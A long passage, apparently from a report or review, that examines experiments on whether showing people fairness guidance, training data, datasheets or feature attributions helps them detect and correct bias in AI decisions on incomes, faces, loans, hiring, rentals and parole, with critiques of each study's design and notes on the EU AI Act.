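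That argument is weaker here because the researchers selected profiles with the same true share of high incomes in both groups. A landlord who predicted every income correctly would have met the standard without considering race. But the researchers told participants to equalise the proportions without explaining that the true proportions were equal, so a participant could reasonably think the task required sacrificing accuracy to meet a quota.

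People who received the full guidance questioned the system's criteria more often than its percentages. Eleven of the 49 rejected the advice, most often because they disagreed with the criteria. One participant, who followed only some of the advice, thought it unfair to predict a high income for someone from Taiwan and a low income for someone from the United States.

The fairness constraint can produce such advice, because one way for the teacher model to close a racial gap is to give extra credit for features more common among non-White people, such as country of origin. The weights may then look like prejudice in the opposite direction, even though they produce equal percentages overall. Showing people the weights lets them object to this method of equalising, which they couldn't see from the percentages alone.

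Some participants who distrusted the advice still changed their criteria after seeing how the system described those criteria. One rejected the system's hints but recognised their own tendency to judge borrowers by occupation. Nine others, however, were left unsure what fairness meant, and four wanted to follow the advice but could not work out how.

Yang and colleagues also observed overcorrection. The guidance did not specify how much to correct, and most people tried to reduce the gap by favouring non-White applicants or women. Favouring these groups too much would create a gap against White applicants or men.

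The guidance presented the biased weights as the participant's own, under the heading "Your criteria". In the Airbnb experiments, people saw less bias in decisions labelled as their own than in decisions they thought were an algorithm's. Researchers could show everyone the same weights and tell only some participants that the weights belong to an algorithm trained on their answers. They would then need to ask for new judgements, because a person who criticises the algorithm may still judge the next applicant the same way as before.

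### How far the gap would have closed anyway

The before-and-after improvement is weaker evidence than it seems because of regression to the mean. When researchers choose people for an extreme score on one test, those people tend to score closer to the average on the next, even if nothing about them has changed. This happens because extreme scores are partly due to chance, which is unlikely to affect the same people in the same way again.

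Chance strongly affects a selection gap based on only 100 profiles. Suppose 37 of the profiles show White people, about the same share as in the full set, and someone with no racial preference picks 20 at random. The gap will typically be several points in one direction or the other, with a standard deviation of about 8. More than a quarter of such people would favour White applicants by at least 3 points and so meet the experiment's definition of biased.

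The cut-off came from a preliminary experiment in which the researchers divided people into thirds. They called the top third "biased" and the bottom third "reverse-biased". People in the top third had gaps of about 3 points or more, and some of them may have differed from the rest only by chance.

The size of the resulting improvement depends on how much people's real preferences vary. If their real gaps vary around zero with a standard deviation of 6 points and luck adds a standard deviation of 8, the measured gaps have a standard deviation of 10, because 6² + 8² = 10². People who score at least 3 on the first test will average about 10 on it but only about 3.6 on a second test, because real differences account for just 36% of the variance in scores. Almost two-thirds of their apparent bias would disappear without any guidance. These numbers are illustrative, but some regression is almost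 certain when the same test is used to select people and measure their starting point.

Participants also had reasons to close the gap even if they had not changed their minds. Their instructions were to select equal proportions from each group, and those whose answers met certain standards of accuracy and fairness earned an extra $7.50, as much as the basic payment for everything after the first test. From the percentages, they could see how far they still had to go. A participant could therefore earn the bonus by keeping count, and some comments suggest that people did something close to this. It is unclear whether they would do the same for a landlord or a bank that offered no such bonus.

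It is also unclear whether the first test measured prejudice. All the participants were Asian, and most were guessing the incomes of people in the United States. Someone who believed that White Americans earn more on average could have produced a gap without disliking anyone. Such a belief may be easier to set aside for an hour than a hostile attitude.

None of this undermines the comparison between the two displays, because the researchers selected, instructed and paid both groups in the same way. Luck does make the comparison less sensitive. With about 50 people in each group and the standard deviation of 10 points from the example, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more. The researchers may have missed a modest advantage of the fuller explanation.

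Because everyone received at least the percentages, the experiment can't separate their effect from regression, practice and the promise of a bonus. A third group that repeated the tests without feedback would have shown how much the gap shrank without it. The researchers could also have tested everyone twice before giving feedback, using the first result to choose participants and the second as their starting point. That would have removed most of the regression while still giving every participant feedback.

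## Showing users the training data

The charts that compared "Your criteria" with "Fair criteria" showed people a summary that software had calculated. A simpler option is to show people some of the examples a model learned from and let them look for bias themselves. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (Chen, Jang and Sundar, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 769 people in total. Participants tried a prototype that supposedly recognised emotions in faces, and saw some of the faces in its training data. Most did not notice when race and emotion were linked in those faces or when a racial group was missing.

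### Five sets of faces

Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes the design. In the first experiment, the happy faces were mostly White and the unhappy faces mostly Black. In the second, a racial group was missing, so that participants saw, for example, only White faces in both categories. Most participants in these two experiments were White. For the third, the researchers recruited equal numbers of Black and White people and compared five sets of training faces:

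- happy White faces and unhappy Black faces
- happy Black faces and unhappy White faces
- only White faces
- only Black faces
- faces with no link between race and emotion.

The researchers asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally. In all three experiments, most participants saw no bias. Chen had presented a similar result at a conference in 2024. In Elon University's *Chris Chen advances AI communication research with new publications* (2024), she says people thought a training set with happy White faces and unhappy Black faces was "just as biased as" a balanced one.

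The question was about the system rather than the photographs, so a participant could have seen that all the unhappy faces were Black without realising that this would affect how the system treated people. The answers don't show whether participants made this mistake or missed the pattern entirely, though either would leave the bias in place.

A model trained on the first of the five sets could easily learn to use race to predict happiness. Suppose it has two features, one that is +1 for a smile and −1 for no smile, and another that is +1 for a White face and −1 for a Black one. The two features always have the same value in this set, so a logistic regression that starts with both weights at zero will give them equal weights. It will correctly classify every face that fits the pattern. But for a smiling Black person, the two features cancel out, and the model gives only a 50% chance that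 the person is happy.

### Why the photographs hide the pattern

Every label in such a set can be correct, so checking the faces one at a time reveals nothing. To find the problem, a viewer has to work out what share of the happy faces are White, do the same for the unhappy faces, and compare the two shares. People looking at a page of photographs have little reason to do this, especially when the system is supposed to be about emotion. A table does the work for them, as these counts for an imaginary set of 1,000 faces show:

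| | Happy | Unhappy | Share happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| White faces | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Black faces | 100 | 400 | 20% |

The set contains 500 faces of each race and 500 of each emotion, so it looks balanced to anyone who counts only race or only emotion. The last column clearly shows the link between the two.

Spotting a missing group is easier than comparing proportions, since the viewer only has to notice that none of the faces are Black. Most participants still saw no bias then, so the difficulty of comparing proportions cannot fully explain why people miss it. Some may have noticed that Black faces were missing but assumed that the system would work for everyone. Sundar told Penn State that people often "trust AI to be neutral, even when it isn't".

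### What made people suspicious

Black participants in the third experiment were more likely than White participants to see bias, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black. A set with happy Black faces and unhappy White faces links race to emotion just as strongly, so these participants may have been reacting to a negative portrayal of their own group rather than to the link. If so, a developer who recruits reviewers from an affected group would learn about patterns that insult that group but could miss others that distort the model just as much. The evidence for this difference may also be thin, because if the three experiments were about the same size, only about 25 Black participants saw each of the five sets.

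Seeing the system make more mistakes with one group persuaded most people. Chen told Penn State that people who see such results ignore the training data and judge the system by its performance.

An earlier experiment in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?* (Chen and Sundar, 2023) gives an idea of how strong this effect is. Some participants saw a similar prototype classify two White and two Black faces. When it got both White faces right and both Black faces wrong, they rated its racial bias at 4.07 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 1.70 when it got all four right. The difference is very large, at 1.75 standard deviations, although 4.07 is only about the middle of the scale.

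Four faces are weak evidence of a pattern. If two of them are Black and a system makes two mistakes at random, there is a one in six chance that both mistakes will involve the Black faces. If someone randomly picks eight faces for the happy category from a set of eight White and eight Black faces, the chance that all eight will be White is 1 in 12,870. A skewed set of training faces can therefore be much stronger evidence than the few mistakes that people found convincing.

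People still had some reason to care more about results, because skewed data do not always produce a biased model. Ceccon and colleagues found this when they left a disadvantaged group out of the training data. But unless the developer tests the system on each group before it is used, any bias will show up only after it has harmed people.

### Wrong labels are easier to see

The 2025 experiments concern bias in the developer's choice of faces, not in the labels, so they are only indirect evidence about prejudiced labelling. A prejudiced labeller might label some smiling Black people as unhappy, and a viewer could, in principle, spot those errors one at a time.

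Chen and Sundar's 2023 experiment suggests that people spot such errors when they are common. The researchers told 430 participants that volunteers had labelled nearly 10,000 faces to train the prototype, and then showed them a sample. Some participants saw only correct labels, while others saw a sample in which half the happy faces were labelled "sad" and half the sad faces were labelled "happy". The first group rated the accuracy of the labels at 6.10 out of 7, and the second group rated it at 1.77.

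This was an easy test, because anyone can compare a label with a face. Chen and Sundar note that such a display may not work for hate speech, because people disagree about the right label.

Real errors are also much rarer. If 5% of a dataset's labels are wrong and all the errors involve Black faces, a random sample of a dozen faces will contain no errors 54% of the time. A viewer who did see one would still have to compare the error rates for Black and White faces to recognise prejudice, which is the kind of comparison participants failed to make in the 2025 experiments.

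### Whether the extra trust was justified

Chen and Sundar were mainly interested in trust. They distinguished cognitive trust (a belief that the system is competent and reliable) from emotional trust and from willingness to act on the system's advice. People who saw correct labels found the training data more credible, and those who found it more credible trusted the system more.

Participants who found the training data more credible had more cognitive trust in the system, but only if they had not seen it fail on Black faces. Among participants who had not seen the system at work, the researchers estimated cognitive trust at 3.37 out of 7 for those who found the data least credible and 5.62 for those who found it most credible. Among participants who had seen the biased results, the estimates were 3.53 and 3.66. However, people who found the data credible still felt warmer towards the system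 and were more willing to follow its advice, even after it had misclassified every Black face they saw.

In Elon University's *Chris Chen publishes research exploring algorithmic bias and trust in artificial intelligence* (2023), Chen says that users "tend to blindly trust" the system in these two respects. But across all participants, willingness to follow the system's advice averaged 3.06 out of 7 and emotional trust averaged 2.59, both below the middle of the scale. Much of the gap between Chen's claim and these averages could come from people who sensibly distrusted a system trained on labels that were half wrong.

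Correct labels justify some trust in a model, because training on them should generally make it more accurate. But they don't show that the model is fair, since a set of happy White faces and unhappy Black faces can have perfect labels. A company could also display an unusually good sample. In Penn State's *Transparent labeling of training data may boost trust in artificial intelligence*, Sundar says that displays should inform people and make them think, not persuade them to trust a system blindly.

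The researchers also varied who seemed to do the labelling. Some participants watched a video of a crowd worker, some saw a labelling tool they could not use, and others labelled three faces themselves. None of this significantly changed the link between label quality and people's trust.

*Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), by the same two researchers, reports another experiment with 597 people. Some participants saw that the faces in the training data were racially diverse, or that the labellers were. Seeing either kind of diversity led people to expect a fairer system and to trust it more.

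Both signals can mislead. The imaginary set of 1,000 faces is half Black and half White, so an accurate note about its diversity would reassure people even though the data is badly skewed. Diverse labellers don't guarantee fair labels either, since Black and White participants in the research on offensive language rated African American English similarly. To show that labels are fair, a developer needs to report how the labels differ between groups, because describing the labellers reveals little about their judgements.

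The 2024 experiment also tested whether inviting feedback affects trust. Elon University's *Chris Chen explores how racial diversity cues and user feedback shape trust* reports that when the system was biased, the invitation did not significantly affect whether people intended to use it. When the system was unbiased, the invitation made people less willing to use it, particularly White participants, who took it as a sign that the system was less useful. A company that wants people to use its system may therefore have little reason to ask for corrections that could reveal a bias.

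More recently, the group tried telling people about bias directly. In *Prompt Coaching for Inclusiveness*, Chen, Liao and colleagues tested a tool that warns people about bias and suggests more inclusive wording while they write a request to an image generator. In a study of 344 people, those who received this coaching became more aware of algorithmic bias than those who did not. The tool does not rely on people finding a biased pattern themselves, but greater general awareness of bias does not prove that they could find one in a particular dataset.

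### Charts and answers to questions

Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, replaced sample images with a written and graphical description of the training data. Their display covers five categories: how the developers collected the data, whom the data describe, what uses the data suit, what problems they have, and general information. Bar charts break the data down by characteristics such as gender, race and country.

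The researchers first interviewed 17 people about an early version, and nine of them did not know that machine-learning systems could be unfair. They then showed an improved version to 27 people, who each read about four imaginary systems. The descriptions of a system for bail decisions and one for recognising facial expressions contained warning signs: lopsided demographics, small samples and notes about past problems. The descriptions of a university admissions system and one for identifying speakers showed fairly balanced data.

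| Median rating | Possible range | Balanced data | Data with red flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system | 6–42 | 31.0 | 26.5 |
| Fairness of the system | 4–28 | 22.5 | 17.5 |

Both differences were statistically significant, and experience with machine learning did not significantly affect the ratings. In interviews, 12 of the 27 said the demographic information gave them a clear picture of possible biases. One liked the bar charts because they showed at a glance whether the data came mainly from White people, men or a single country.

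These results look better than those for photographs, probably because participants could read the counts from charts instead of counting for themselves. But the two sets of results are only loosely comparable. Some of the red flags were written warnings, so participants could have lowered their ratings without interpreting a chart. The red flags also always appeared with the same two systems, and people may be warier of software that recommends bail, regardless of its data. Even with the red flags, the median ratings stayed slightly above the middle of each scale. The study had no group without explanations, and Anik and Bunt acknowledge that they relied on participants' reports and did not observe their behaviour.

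Participants sometimes drew unsound conclusions from the charts. One expert saw that most applicants in the admissions data came from Canada and concluded that the model would favour Canadians. It might, but a large share of Canadian applicants does not show that selectors treated them better. Checking that requires comparing the acceptance rates of equally qualified applicants from each country. Separate charts for race and emotion would also show nothing wrong with the imaginary set of 1,000 faces.

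The mere presence of an explanation made five of the 27 participants trust the systems more. Six felt that information about the data was not enough to judge fairness, and three of them, all experts, wanted to know which factors affected the decisions. Feature attribution is one way to show these factors.

### What documentation records about labellers

Anik and Bunt based their questions on datasheets, a standard form of documentation that Gebru and colleagues had proposed for people who build models. A datasheet describes why and how someone created a dataset, what it contains, its intended uses, and who maintains it. CrowdWorkSheets, a framework by Díaz and colleagues, focuses on labelling and the identities of the people who do it.

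An account of the labelling process can be accurate and still reveal little about bias. According to the datasheet-style answer in Anik and Bunt's example, an operator decided each person's expression by looking at the face and the context of the photograph. Readers cannot tell from this whether operators judged Black and White faces differently. A similar description of the St George's data would have included the true statement that experienced selectors had assessed every applicant.

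The studies of offensive-language labels suggest that a more useful record would include every labeller's answer, the instructions and screen layout, and whether labellers understood the dialect. It would also include a comparison of labels between groups for otherwise similar examples. For preference data, a developer could add a computed summary of what voters favoured.

Developers may not collect this information. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes practitioners who often gave labeller diversity low priority because they believed some labelling tasks had objective answers. They also tended to treat disagreement between labellers as a bias to remove. Readers may not ask for this information either. Anik and Bunt dropped a question about who created the dataset because people in the first study found the answer understandable but not very useful.

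### Duties under the EU's AI Act

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act will require developers of "high-risk" systems to examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to take steps to prevent or reduce those biases. It also sets standards for preparing the data, including labelling.

As of December 2026, this duty does not yet apply. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment delayed it. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July. The law firm Garrigues gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include education and employment, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the data duties for Annex III systems are otherwise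 unchanged. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time.

Article 10 does not require a particular test for bias. A developer who only looks through a sample of faces could miss the same patterns that participants missed in the 2025 experiments. Counting labels by race works better, but it requires data on race, which European privacy law restricts. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect some kinds of bias.

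Since 2 August 2025, the Act has also required developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office gained powers to enforce the rules for these models a year later. The summary can describe the data's sources without revealing how raters voted or whether they treated groups differently. Developers of high-risk systems will have to describe their labelling procedures in technical documentation, but that documentation is for regulators, and applicants rejected by such a system will have no general right to read it.

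## Showing decision-makers which features a model used

Recruiters and loan officers who use a model usually see its recommendation for one person at a time and decide whether to follow it. They can learn little about that person from a description of the training data, so developers often show them a feature attribution instead.

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether showing people which features a model used makes their decisions fairer. People overrode the model more often when shown that it relied on gendered words than when shown that it relied on words about the job. Their overrides were no more accurate, though, and the apparent gain in fairness came from moving errors from one group to another.

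### Professors and teachers

The 600 participants each read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher, earning £0.05 for every correct answer. A model gave a recommendation for each biography. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups of equal size:

- The first group saw only the recommendation.
- The second group also saw highlighted words about the job, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd".
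- The third group instead saw highlighted words that predict a person's sex. These included pronouns and "husband", but also less obvious words such as "dance" and "engineering".

The highlighting reflected how two real models worked, one trained on job words and the other on gendered words. The researchers picked 14 biographies on which the models agreed, so all three groups saw the same recommendations. Eight were correct. The other six all followed gender stereotypes, as the models classified three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

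| What participants saw | Share of recommendations they overrode | Share of overrides that were right | Share of all decisions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 40.4% | 62% | 59.5% |
| Job words | 39.0% | 59% | 56.9% |
| Gendered words | 43.5% | 59% | 58.0% |

People who saw gendered words overrode the model 4.5 percentage points more often than people who saw job words, but in both groups about 59% of the overrides were correct. Seeing gendered words led to about three more overrides per 100 decisions than seeing the recommendation alone, and roughly three-quarters of the extra overrides were mistakes. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant.

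The model can give the right answer for a bad reason. It may classify someone as a teacher because the biography says "she", and she may in fact be a teacher. Rejecting that reason tells the reader nothing more about her job. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports that explanations have often failed to help people accept a model's right answers and override its wrong ones, and that in many experiments they made people worse at this.

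### How errors can move between groups

By one common measure, the gendered words did make decisions fairer. Schoeffer and colleagues compared how often participants mistook women and men professors for teachers, an error that could keep someone from getting a suitable job offer.

| What participants saw | Women professors they took for teachers | Men professors they took for teachers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
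| Recommendation only | 41.3% | 21.9% | 19 points |
| Job words | 41.1% | 17.0% | 24 points |
| Gendered words | 36.6% | 26.9% | 10 points |

The gap was half as large when gendered words were highlighted as when nothing was, but about half of that reduction came from extra mistakes about men. Each participant saw four women professors and three men professors. On average, people mistook about 2.3 of these seven for teachers in both conditions, so highlighting gendered words spread the errors more evenly but did not reduce their number.

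Women professors still benefited, and it may be fairer for two groups to share errors than for one to suffer most of them. But the reviewers had only become more willing to classify women as professors and men as teachers, regardless of their actual jobs. An employer who looked only at the gap could wrongly conclude that its reviewers had learned to catch the model's mistakes. If a model's mistakes ran against the stereotype, the same habit would add to them.

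Highlighting job words widened the gap because participants accepted more recommendations that a man was a professor. They made fewer mistakes about male professors but mistook more male teachers for professors (67.0%, compared with 58.9% with no highlighting). In Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a University of Texas summary of the experiment, De-Arteaga says that explanations don't lead people to make better or fairer decisions.

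### Judging a model by its reasons

Earlier research mostly studied whether people thought a model was fair, not what they did with its recommendations. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked 160 online workers to rate the fairness of predictions about whether defendants in Florida would reoffend. One model had learned to count being African American against a defendant. The researchers trained another on data they had altered to reduce this bias, and the workers rated its predictions as fairer on average.

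Dodge and colleagues also compared four kinds of explanation. The one that best exposed unfairness in a particular case stated that the prediction would have changed if the defendant had been of another race. Collier ran the same test at St George's. But this explanation lowered fairness ratings only among people who already thought it unfair to use race, and a third of participants thought it fair or had no strong view. An explanation can show people that a model uses race without persuading them that this is wrong.

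In the biography experiment, people who saw gendered words rated the model's fairness at 2.54 out of 5, compared with 3.53 for those who saw job words. People who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of the model's recommendations, while those who gave the highest overrode 31%. Both correct and incorrect overrides increased as ratings fell, so the overrides were no better among people who rated the model as less fair.

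The two groups had received identical recommendations, so the difference in ratings came entirely from the highlighted words. Highlighting job-related words made stereotyped mistakes seem more acceptable.

### How a feature attribution is computed

Schoeffer and colleagues used LIME to choose which words to highlight. LIME is a program that makes small changes to an input and measures how the prediction responds. SHAP, another popular method, takes the difference between one person's score and the model's average score and divides it among the features. Starting from the average, it adds the person's features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change each feature makes to the score.

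Suppose a model scores loan applicants on three features, and the average score is 0.50. One applicant has good savings, a steady job and a degree from a women's college. Knowing only about the savings, or only about the job, raises the expected score to 0.60. Knowing about both raises it to 0.80, because the model adds extra points for the combination. The college lowers the score by 0.10 whatever else is known, so the final score is 0.70.

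Three features can be added in six orders. Savings come before the job in three of them and add 0.10, and come after it in the other three and add 0.20. Their attribution is the average, 0.15. The job also gets 0.15, by the same calculation, and the college gets −0.10. The attributions add up to the applicant's score:

0.50 + 0.15 + 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.70

In *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2019), Jain, Reddy and Ghosh propose using such figures to detect discrimination. They treat a model as satisfying demographic parity if the attributions for a protected attribute, ignoring sign, average close to zero. In a model they trained on the Florida data, race had an average attribution of 0.05. When they shuffled race at random among the defendants, this fell to 0.01.

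A large attribution for a feature such as sex is a useful warning, but a small one can falsely reassure. A model that never receives an applicant's sex has an attribution of zero for it, even if the model uses a proxy, as the apprenticeship model used postcode. Suppose half of the loan applicants are women, and 40% of those women attended a women's college. Attributions for the college feature average zero across all applicants, so if each woman who attended loses 0.1, everyone else gains 0.025. Women then score 0.05 lower on average than men with equally good savings and jobs, although no chart shows a bar for sex.

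The bar for the college is accurate, but only readers who know who attends such colleges will recognise it as bias.

An explanation showing that a model used an applicant's sex doesn't prove the model is unfair either. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that using a protected attribute can sometimes help a disadvantaged group. For example, if career breaks made women's past earnings a poor guide to their future income, a model that knew an applicant's sex could adjust for this.

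People can also deliberately make attributions look innocent. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research in which designers manipulated explanations to hide how a model reached its decisions. They also cite an experiment in which people trusted a system about as much when its explanations contained no real information as when they were genuine. A company that chooses both the model and the explanation could therefore pass a review by people who see only the explanation.

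### A women's college as a proxy

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice a proxy in a feature attribution, and whether telling them about it helps. They asked 350 people in the United States to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. The loans were real, but the researchers invented a sex and a university for each applicant. They assigned sex so that 60% of the men and 40% of the women had repaid on time, to imitate records from a biased past. Some of the universities were women's colleges.

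Each profile listed five ordinary features, such as the size of the loan, and either the applicant's sex or the applicant's university, but not both. Participants judged ten profiles, received more information about the model, and judged ten more. In each set, the model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time. Of the 350 participants, 206 also saw a bar chart of how much each listed feature contributed to the prediction.

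Between the two sets, everyone learned that the model favoured men and failed the 80% rule. Under this US guideline, one group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of another's. Some of the people who saw universities also learned which ones women mostly attended.

Goyal and colleagues measured fairness by dividing the acceptance rate for women by the rate for men. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment, and the model's own decisions had a ratio of 0.67. The table shows how each kind of information changed this ratio and participants' ratings of the model's fairness on a five-point scale. A fall in the rating means more people recognised the bias. Asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

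| Information added | Sex listed: fairness rating | Sex listed: ratio | University listed: fairness rating | University listed: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart, before any disclosure | −0.89* | −0.13* | +0.11 | −0.10* |
| Model's bias, without chart | −0.29 | +0.09 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Model's bias and link between university and sex, without chart | not tested | not tested | −0.42* | +0.06 |
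| Model's bias, with chart | −0.01 | +0.09 | −0.43* | +0.10* |
| Model's bias and link between university and sex, with chart | not tested | not tested | −0.66* | +0.16* |

The bar chart helped people recognise the bias when it listed sex, but not when it listed the university. In both cases it made their decisions less fair. Their acceptance rate for women fell by 13 percentage points when the profile listed sex and by 7 when it listed the university, while their acceptance rate for men did not change significantly. Some people seem to have used the chart to justify the model's answer. For example, people who saw a negative bar for a women's college wrote that the applicant had not gone to a good college.

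Telling people about the bias worked best when they also had the chart and knew which universities women attended. Even then, it did little more than undo the harm from the chart. People who had the chart and all the disclosures were more aware of the bias than people who had neither, but their decisions were not significantly fairer. The gains from disclosure are also less certain than the harm from the chart. No group judged the second set of profiles without a disclosure, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

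Knowing about a bias did not always make people want to correct it. One participant wrote, "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". The participant was right in a narrow sense, because the researchers had arranged the data so that women repaid less often. Following the model more closely raised people's estimated accuracy by about 4 points when the profile listed sex and 2 when it listed the university. As in the experiment with census incomes, people trying only to predict the recorded outcome had a reason to accept the bias.

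A bar for sex led to less fair decisions in the loan experiment, while gendered words narrowed the gap in the biography experiment. One possible reason is that people who saw gendered words saw almost no acceptable reason for the recommendation. In the loan experiment, sex was only one bar among several, so people could disapprove of it and still find grounds to agree with the model. One participant disregarded gender but rejected a woman because of the other negative bars. Most real attributions also mix acceptable and unacceptable reasons.

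### Bids for rented rooms

Wang, Liang and Yin (2023), in *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness*, also found that explanations made decisions less fair, this time with respect to race. Their 459 participants acted as travel agents, bidding for one-night stays in real New York Airbnb listings. If a bid met or exceeded the host's hidden asking price, the agent earned half of what was left of the client's budget. With a $200 budget and a $140 asking price, a bid of $150 would earn $25 (which the researchers converted to 12.5 cents), while a bid of $130 would earn nothing.

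Some participants bid without a model's help. The others saw a model's estimate of the asking price for the first ten listings. The model was either strongly biased against Black hosts or almost unbiased. Some of the participants who saw estimates also saw colours showing which features had raised or lowered them. With the strongly biased model, the colours showed that the host being Black had lowered the estimate considerably.

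Participants who used the strongly biased model bid less to Black hosts than to White hosts, and explanations widened the difference. One test compared bids on two very similar listings, one from a host of each race. Across both models, the median participant bid the same amount to both hosts without explanations, but with them bid 3.6% of the budget less to the Black host, or about $7 on a $200 budget. Across all ten listings, the median difference grew from 1.1% to 2.3% of the budget. Both increases were statistically significant, though not by a wide margin.

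To find out why, the researchers measured how far the model had pulled each bid:

influence = (bid − average unaided bid) / (model's estimate − average unaided bid)

If people working alone bid $150 on average and the model's estimate is $110, a bid of $130 gives an influence of 0.5. When the strongly biased model's estimate was below the unaided average, it lowered bids to Black hosts more than bids to White hosts. People were therefore following the model's biased estimates unequally, which was a second source of bias. Explanations seemed to increase this unequal influence, but the result fell just short of statistical significance.

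Black hosts in the dataset charged about $135 a night, compared with $162 for White hosts with similar listings. The explanation therefore gave participants a clue that could earn them money, and they may have used it without accepting the bias as fair. The experiment can't separate people who trusted the model's reasons from people who saw a way to bid lower.

The researchers then removed the model, and participants bid on ten more listings alone. This time the differences between Black and White hosts did not vary significantly between any of the groups, including the one that had never used a model. (Goyal and colleagues describe this result as if the unfairness had persisted.) Wang and colleagues suggest that people learned little from the model because they had used it only ten times and found out only at the end whether their bids had succeeded. A loan officer who uses the same model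 every day for years might learn more from it.

### From the model back to the labels

Decisions that people make with a model's help can become the labels for the next model. A biased recommendation can therefore affect the training data even if the person deciding doesn't share the bias, much as labellers who saw a model's suggested labels gave answers closer to the model's.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) measured how much biased recommendations affect hiring decisions. Their 528 participants completed 1,526 usable scenarios for 16 occupations. In each scenario, they had four minutes to choose three of five applicants. Two were White men, two were equally qualified men from another group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth was clearly unqualified. The researchers simulated the recommendations and gave no reasons for them.

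The researchers left out scenarios in which someone chose the unqualified applicant, so every remaining choice favoured one group, giving it two places and the other group one. For high-status jobs, people who saw no recommendations favoured the White applicants 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the system recommended only the White applicants, and fell to 9% when it recommended only the non-White applicants. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor favoured the White applicants for these jobs about 45 percentage points less often when the system recommended only non-White applicants than they did without recommendations.

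The 90% figure is the share of decisions in which White applicants took two of the three places, so it overstates how many more White applicants people chose. Each applicant's chance of selection gives a clearer picture of the labels these decisions would produce.

| Recommendations for high-status jobs | Each White applicant's chance | Each non-White applicant's chance | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
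| None | 75% | 75% | about 0 points |
| Moderately biased towards White applicants | 88% | 63% | 25 points |
| Only White applicants recommended | 95% | 55% | 40 points |

A model trained on the decisions in the last row would learn from a 40-point gap between equally qualified applicants, though people showed no such gap when they chose alone. The company's existing model would also look accurate when judged against these decisions, as GPT-4 did when judged against labels it had influenced.

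Recommendations may have less influence in real hiring. The four qualified applicants were equally good, so participants could follow the recommendation without choosing a weaker applicant, and the participants were online workers rather than recruiters. Some results also suggest that people can resist the recommendations. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status made less stereotyped choices, by up to 13 points, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

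Whether the bias lasts depends on how much of it people pass on. In the loan and rental experiments, people's decisions were less biased than the model's. None of the experiments trained a new model on people's decisions, so the figures here are only illustrative. If a model has a 20-point gap, reviewers pass on three-quarters of it, and each new model copies their decisions exactly, the gap falls to 15 points after one round of retraining and to about 6 after four. If an explanation makes reviewers more accepting of the model's recommendations, so that they pass on nine-tenths of the gap each round, about 13 points remain after four rounds. In the hiring experiment, people's choices did not differ significantly from the moderately biased recommendations they saw. If people follow a model that closely, the gap might hardly shrink.

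A company could interrupt this cycle by hiding the recommendation in a random sample of cases and training the next model only on those. The hiring participants chose evenly when they had no recommendations, and the bidders showed no significant racial gap once the model was removed. But unaided decisions are better labels only if the people making them are fair, and the selectors at St George's were biased without any model influencing them.

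## Showing the size of a model's bias beside parole recommendations

Feature attribution shows why a model gave one person a particular score, but decision-makers may also want to know whether the model treats groups differently. In a study published in November 2026, Daish and colleagues had 48 people decide whether to grant parole, sometimes with a chart showing the AI's racial bias. They conclude that the chart made decisions fairer. However, people made more decisions when they had more help, and this difference alone could have produced most of the improvement.

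### What the chart displays

The idea came from *Raising User Awareness of Bias-Leakage via Proxies in AI Models* by Daish, Roach and Dix (2023), who wanted to show decision-makers how bias reaches a model through proxies. The parole study's chart has a line for the AI's overall bias and a bar for each feature's contribution to it.

The overall bias, S, is a difference in precision. Precision here is the share of people denied parole who do go on to reoffend. If it is 70% for White candidates and 60% for Black candidates, S is 10 points, because more of the AI's denials of Black candidates are mistakes. A developer would calculate each bar by shuffling that feature's values among the candidates:

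bar = S − average bias after shuffling

Suppose a developer shuffles the number of prior crimes three times and the bias comes out at 5, 3 and 4 points. The average is 4, so the bar for prior crimes is 6 points long.

The bars can mislead when features are correlated. *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation* (2026), which proposes a similar method, warns that shuffling may not reveal a feature's contribution if other features are correlated with both it and the protected attribute. If prior crimes and juvenile offences carry much the same information about race, the model can still get that information from one when the other is shuffled. Both bars could then be short even if the two features together cause most of the bias.

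### Parole decisions with and without the chart

The participants were American, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women. They saw profiles based on COMPAS, a dataset of Florida defendants that includes whether each person reoffended. Daish and colleagues copied each criminal history so that it appeared equally often with each race and sex, and added photographs of faces. Half the candidates in every group had reoffended.

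Everyone made decisions under three conditions, in an order that varied between participants:

- 8 decisions alone
- 16 decisions with an AI's recommendation to grant or deny parole
- 32 decisions with a recommendation and the chart.

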